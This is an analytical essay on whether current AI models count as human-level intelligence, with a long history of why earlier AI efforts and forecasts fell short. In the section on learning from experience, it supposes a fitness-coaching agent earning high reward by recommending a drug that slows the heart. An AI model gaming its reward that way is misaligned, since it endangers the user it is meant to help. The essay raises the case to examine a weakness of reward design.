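In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best of nine models, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

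The control software may explain some of these failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, taking a median of almost 17 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, and the median fell to four minutes. Still, a system that rarely manages to put a dish in a rack is not ready to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

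### What each definition requires

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues that it does. It takes general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth across many fields, without requiring perfection or universal ability, since no person has either. Models converse well enough to pass Turing's test. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Models also do expert work in many subjects. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also don't think it matters how much training models need, because we don't judge people's expertise by how long it took to acquire.

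This verdict depends almost entirely on how general intelligence is defined. Chen and colleagues could accept everything Epoch found and keep their conclusion, since many intelligent people couldn't do Epoch's work. Their argument is less convincing about learning. Most people who can't do a job on the first day can improve with practice, and that ability was a large part of what Voss and others had meant by "general".

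Some people in the industry agree with Chen and colleagues' conclusion. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, though he was launching a product at the time. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do most jobs.

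Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set out a more detailed standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and assess it on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

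Both models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so a current model would presumably score well above 57. But a model that still got zero for storing memories couldn't score more than 90, even with full marks on everything else. Tests like Epoch's board game can help show whether that zero still applies, but the answer also depends on what counts as memory. A model with a very long prompt can look up what happened last week, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the missing ability. The score also depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally, and someone who cared mainly about scientific research might give mathematics more weight than hearing.

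DeepMind's Shane Legg now uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that on November 25, 2026, he provisionally put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 65 percent, so he did not think it had clearly arrived by then.

This bar is low in that it requires nothing exceptional. Refuting a famous hypothesis brings a model no closer to meeting it if the model fails at ordinary things that most people can do. Legg's verdict therefore depends more on facts than Chen and colleagues' does. If models started to learn reliably from experience and stopped making basic errors of judgment, he would have much less reason to withhold the label, though people could still disagree about which abilities are typical.

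Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, has the strictest definition of AGI. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the kind of invention only a few people have managed. He has proposed training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years.

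Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test, so it is a strange test for human-level intelligence in the everyday sense. Hassabis chose it because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and Einstein's work shows what a human brain can do. The AI results of 2026 are relevant but don't settle whether a model could pass, because researchers had already posed most of those problems precisely, while Einstein had to work out what a new theory of gravity should look like. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use for training today, and a model might fail just because it had too little to learn from.

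### Researchers who want a different method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes per second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He also argues that small errors compound over a long answer. If each token has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, only about 0.004 percent of 1,000-token answers will stay on course.

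The second argument has held up badly. It assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but models trained with reinforcement learning often notice an error and try something else. They could hardly finish tasks that take a person a day if they didn't. The first argument is harder to dismiss, especially after the laundry trials. But the number of bytes a child sees is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and children who are born blind still grow up intelligent.

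AMI Labs is working on world models, which predict what will happen next and what different actions would change. LeCun's preferred design works roughly like this:

1. Hide part of a video.
2. Have one network, the encoder, turn the visible part into a list of numbers.
3. Have a second network predict the numbers that the encoder would produce for the hidden part.
4. Adjust the networks to make the prediction more accurate.

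Because the second network predicts a summary and not the individual pixels, it doesn't need to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. A robot can use it to plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun's former group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. In 2025, robots using it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

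That is impressive for so little robot data, but language models are also improving at this kind of work. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. This weakens the claim that robots need a separate method, though it doesn't show that language models will learn to grasp as reliably as people do.

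David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, objects instead to the models' reliance on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people limits a system to what people already think. A model trained on the writing of 300 years ago, for example, would have explained the world in Newtonian terms. To find a better explanation, they say, an agent has to act, observe what happens and revise its ideas, much as AlphaZero did. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience.

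The leading developers have accepted part of this. They use reinforcement learning heavily, and their models have produced proofs that were not in their training data. The disagreement is mostly about whether to start from human text. OpenAI's experience with Universe is a reason to start there, since an agent that knows nothing may never stumble on a reward. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because one side wins most games, however badly both sides play.

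Most activities have no built-in score, so Silver and Sutton propose using things that people can measure to set rewards. An agent that coaches someone on fitness might earn rewards based on heart rate, sleep and exercise. But it could also earn a high reward by recommending a drug that slows the heart. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust the reward. This would catch some of these problems, but it would also make the agent depend on human judgment again.

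## Which explanation of the earlier failures fits the record?

Richard Sutton thinks AI researchers kept failing because they put their own knowledge into their programs, which is partly why he wants AI to learn from its own experience. Others blame slow computers, a lack of data, impatient sponsors, or a misjudgment of how hard the problem was. All five could be partly true, but under each we would expect different projects to have done well, so the history gives some evidence for or against each.

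### Were the computers too slow?

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, made the case for computing power while working with the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated how far it fell short of human vision:

- The eye delivers about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and the brain applies roughly a thousand simple operations to each image, such as finding edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second.
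- A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of that size.
- The computer was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow.

A second estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain, also came to about a million. Moravec expected prices to fall fast enough that a million dollars would buy this much computing power within ten years. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he thought researchers could then try crude methods and improve the ones that worked, as aircraft designers did once they had good engines.

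An unsigned reply followed 17 days later, in a computer directory labeled with John McCarthy's initials. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubts that even a billion times more power would be enough with the ideas of the day. It also makes the very good objection that a slow computer can still run a program slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. He had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

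This objection works against someone who already has the program and lacks only speed. It doesn't work nearly as well if the program has to learn, because learning can take vastly more computation than running the result. Training a language model takes about six calculations per weight for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI put the total at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of mid-2001, a few months after Webmind closed, managed about 7 × 10¹² operations a second:

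$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{7 \times 10^{12}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ years}$$

This comparison somewhat understates what was possible in 2001. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while neural networks can train with much less precise numbers, so a machine designed for the job would have been faster. Researchers have also found more efficient ways to train since GPT-3. But even if these two factors together made training 100 times faster, it would still have occupied the world's fastest computer for 14 years.

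A lack of computing power explains very well why nobody had a large language model in 2001, but it explains less well why some projects got further than others. Japan's Fifth Generation project built fast parallel machines, Deep Blue had hundreds of custom chips, and the Human Brain Project had supercomputers, yet none produced anything general.

Moravec's own target, the power of a million PDP-10s, also poses a problem for his explanation. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, so the target was about 10¹² instructions a second. The supercomputer of 2001 was already past that, though it belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory and nobody was trying to build a mind on it. In Moravec's defense, AI researchers had mostly been using far weaker machines. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, complained that advanced AI and robotics systems had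 been stuck for decades at about a million instructions a second, while computers in general kept improving.

### Did researchers build in too much by hand?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same cycle has repeated throughout the history of AI. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone else does much better with search or learning, which can use far more computation.

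He blames the short length of research projects. Moravec had reported that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, computing gets about four times cheaper during a three-year project, and adding knowledge by hand can easily seem more worthwhile. Over 30 years it gets a million times cheaper, and the methods that can use the extra power work better.

Sutton gives speech recognition as an example. In a competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. He tells similar stories about vision, Go and chess. The chess example is only partly right, because Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions but also used a great deal of chess knowledge that people had built into its chips.

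Cyc fits the theory almost perfectly. People typed knowledge into it for decades, but the pace rose only slowly, and systems that learned from text overtook it at understanding English. Expert systems and Watson also fit fairly well.

But projects with much less built-in knowledge also failed. The General Problem Solver relied on a general search method. Webmind tried to learn language from patterns in text but didn't work very well. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on relatively simple examples but didn't scale up to complex problems. Someone who had fully accepted Sutton's lesson in 1985 would have given up a program that saved its owner $40 million a year in favor of networks that couldn't yet do much. The lesson depends on cheap computation, so it isn't really a separate explanation from Moravec's. It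 adds that extra computation is of little use to a method that can't take advantage of it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human work moved rather than disappeared. People designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and they assembled and labeled the training examples. When they left something out, the networks made mistakes. For example, one network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. A person wouldn't do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but nobody had built in a way to recognize an object's color under different lighting.

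Brooks is right that somebody always has to do the work, but with language models the same work can benefit many more tasks. An engineer who wrote a rule for XCON improved one program for configuring computers, while an engineer who improves the training of a language model may improve its performance on thousands of tasks. Brooks also thought that the cost of training was unsustainable because only very large companies could afford it. He was right that only those companies could afford it, but they kept paying for it.

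Sutton isn't sure that language models support his lesson. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that they use massive computation "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake. He also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that doesn't have to hold for the next.

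In the same interview, Sutton said that "weak methods have just totally won". "Weak methods" is the old term for general methods, and Newell and Simon had applied it to the General Problem Solver's approach. They had also concluded, correctly, that experts need a huge store of specific knowledge. Language models have such a store, but they acquired it through a general method, and nobody had to write it down specially for them.

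### Was there too little to learn from?

But common sense became available to machines only after an enormous number of people had put their writing online for their own reasons, which is the best argument that data was the missing ingredient. Douglas Lenat's team planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia with about 30,000 short articles. If each article was 100 tokens long, GPT-3's training text was as long as 100,000 such encyclopedias.

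If data was the main obstacle, learning should have succeeded first where examples were easy to get, and that is roughly what happened. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed by playing against itself, and became the best player in the world at three board games before any language model was much use. Watson did far better at the quiz, where examples were plentiful, than in cancer care, where they were scarce. Robots still have little data about handling laundry, and those directed by language models still can't load a washing machine.

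However, a lack of data is a poor explanation for the earliest failures. Neither the General Problem Solver nor Soar could have used a library of text. By Webmind's time, text was less scarce than computing power. Google announced in June 2000 that its index covered more than a billion web addresses, and GPT-2 later learned a good deal from only 8 million pages.

The amount of data needed also depends on the method. Brooks points out that people often need only a handful of examples where a network may need millions or billions. A child learns to talk from far less language than GPT-3 was trained on. So the shortage of text was a barrier to language models, but we don't know whether it was a barrier to general intelligence, because some undiscovered method might have needed only as much text as one good library holds.

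More data doesn't guarantee the right kind of learning either. Mitchell describes networks that found shortcuts, which are patterns in the training examples that led to correct answers for the wrong reasons. Such a network can get every example right and then fail when the pattern changes.

### Did sponsors and careers reward the wrong work?

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote in 1995 that the field had shifted its focus during the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs. His later history of AI lists among that decade's difficulties the Mansfield Amendment, a US law that pushed DARPA toward research with a definite military purpose. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) collects these passages and others. But Nilsson also said that overall funding had held up because sponsors hoped for useful applications, and one of his reasons for the shift was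 that general systems were very hard to build.

The complaint is more about what the money paid for than how much there was. DARPA's sponsorship provides some evidence for this, since the agency wanted definite products to show Congress, and its land vehicle project narrowed in scope as engineers prepared for demonstrations.

Researchers also had careers and funding to protect. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to put the words "artificial intelligence" on job applications. Moravec thought researchers avoided discussing one of the main obstacles, their lack of computing power, partly because they feared sponsors might decide that AI was impractical and stop funding it.

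Short-term funding does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because most projects with patient sponsors did not do much better. Cyc and Vicarious both had such sponsors, and neither produced general-purpose AI. DeepMind and OpenAI succeeded with patient backers, but they also started after computing power and data had become far more plentiful.

McCarthy, by contrast, thought AI still needed basic ideas. In 1977 he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Ten years later Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office, used much the same argument to cut AI budgets. It's hard to say whether more money for basic research would have produced the Einsteins, because we can't observe the research that nobody funded. That makes this explanation the hardest of the five to test.

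Commercial demand also paid for much of what eventually worked. Sales to video game players funded the graphics chips that researchers later used to train neural networks, and most of the people who wrote the text on the web had no interest in AI. No sponsor of research on general intelligence could have afforded to create the chips or the text from scratch.

### Did people misjudge the difficulty?

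At a meeting in 2006 to mark 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy said that "AI was harder than we thought". Mitchell blames four mistaken assumptions:

- Progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.
- Whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. Herbert Simon thought everything interesting in the mind took longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognize your mother. Recognition turned out to be one of the hard parts.
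- A program does what its name suggests. Drew McDermott proposed in 1976 that a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body or emotions.

These assumptions explain bad forecasts better than they explain bad programs. Even if Simon had known how hard the problem was, the General Problem Solver would still have needed people to set up every task. But misjudgments can also misdirect research, as when some early researchers thought chess was the core of human intelligence.

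Later events have only partly supported Mitchell's list. Her examples of the first mistake include calling Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 steps toward something more general. This was wrong or greatly exaggerated for Deep Blue and Watson, but it now looks right for GPT-3. Unlike them, GPT-3 could already do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Language models have also gained a very broad range of abilities without having bodies, although they remain much worse at physical work. Mitchell also cites Shane Legg's 2008 forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s as an example of the field's optimism. That forecast may be a few years early by Legg's current estimate, but it was far better than most.

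### How bad were the forecasts?

If people misjudged how hard the problem was, their old forecasts should show it, and some famous ones clearly do. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine smarter than any person would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years.

Other quotations are less reliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article has many errors. Muehlhauser also argues that people exaggerate Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the same 1960 passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. This is a weaker defense than it seems, because people can have a comparative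 advantage in the jobs they do relatively best even if machines do every job better.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that 21 of 62 forecasts by experts (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 by non-experts (39 percent). They concluded that the experts did no better than the non-experts, and sensibly attributed this to a lack of feedback. People learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever been able to do that with forecasts of human-level AI.

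The comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Brooks, Moravec, Good and two others were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

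Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by type of forecaster. The share predicting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years was 54 percent among AGI researchers, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. The samples were small, and the differences don't show which group was more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

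AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, cleaned up the data further by removing duplicates, survey averages and forecasts that weren't really about general AI, and adding a few that were missing. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 forecasts, which typically put human-level AI 30 years away. All six from before 1980 put it sooner than that. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below 30 years, all six would fall below it by chance only one time in 64, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

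But those six people weren't necessarily typical of their field. People with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them, and surveys tend to give later dates than public statements. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. About 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that these answers are not especially optimistic. The largest group expected human-level AI after 2022, which was a very good forecast.

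Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the others, and they took this as a sign that the newer ones would fail too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because of a selection effect. Suppose that in 1990 one person predicts human-level AI by 2010 and another predicts it by 2050. By 2012, only the first forecast can have failed. A collection of failed forecasts will therefore always consist of those with early dates, even if most people at the time predicted later ones.

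### Would more money or patience have been enough?

The table compares six projects on the conditions behind four of the explanations. The entries are rough judgments.

| Project | Huge amounts of computation | Learned most of its knowledge | Broad data | Patient backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cyc, first ten years | No | No | No | Yes |
| Webmind | No | Partly | Partly | No |
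| Vicarious | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patience seems to have been helpful but nowhere near enough. AlphaZero is the most informative failure, because it had nearly everything GPT-3 had except varied material to learn from. Computation, learning and broad data all seem to have been necessary for the kind of general system that eventually arrived. We can't say whether every kind of general intelligence requires them, since people may have missed a method that needs less.

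In the 1970s no realistic amount of money would have bought a large language model. GPT-3's weights take about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Moravec puts the 1975 price of memory chips at a tenth of a cent per bit, so just holding the weights in memory would have cost about $2.8 billion. DARPA's whole Strategic Computing program later spent about $1 billion over ten years.

By 2001 the answer is less clear. Training a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights and 20 tokens of text for each, takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which the fastest supercomputer of the time could in theory have done in about 15 months. A determined government might therefore have produced a crude general-purpose model long before OpenAI did. But it would have had to commit that computer to predicting text without the transformer, which nobody had invented yet, and without evidence from smaller models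 that the result would be worth having. Webmind could never have afforded this, and it would have spent most of another five years' funding on a different design.

Money and patience probably mattered most after 2010, when the other ingredients were within reach. Even then, they may have helped mainly by letting labs change direction. OpenAI began with games and Universe, then moved its effort to language models after a small experiment with Amazon reviews worked surprisingly well. A company with six months of cash and a promised product would have found that change much harder.

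### What could people have known at the time?

Much of this is obvious only in hindsight. Somebody in 1976 could have read Moravec's essay, extended his price trend and made a fair guess at the computing power of 2020. They could even have known about the task of predicting text, because in 1951 Claude Shannon had published experiments on predicting the next letter of English. But they had little reason to connect the two. Sutton had believed in general learning methods for decades, and he still told Patel that he was surprised by how well neural networks handled language.

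The skeptics were easier to recognize, though not easier to evaluate. Muehlhauser considers Hubert Dreyfus's criticism the most substantive of the early years and guesses, without confidence, that he would have found it persuasive at the time. Someone persuaded by Dreyfus would have been right about the General Problem Solver, but might then have dismissed neural networks too. McCarthy's side of the argument with Moravec was also reasonable in 1976, because nobody had a brute-force program that needed only a faster machine to succeed.

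This history is also hard to learn from because people remember a small and unusual part of it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, all chosen from among the best known. The projects in the table are famous too, and only one of the six, GPT-3, became general. With a single success, anything unique to GPT-3 can look like the cause, even the digit in its name.

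A better comparison would include the many neural networks that had plenty of data and computing power by the standards of their day and accomplished nothing memorable. They rarely appear in histories of AI, so readers can easily overestimate how reliably that combination works.
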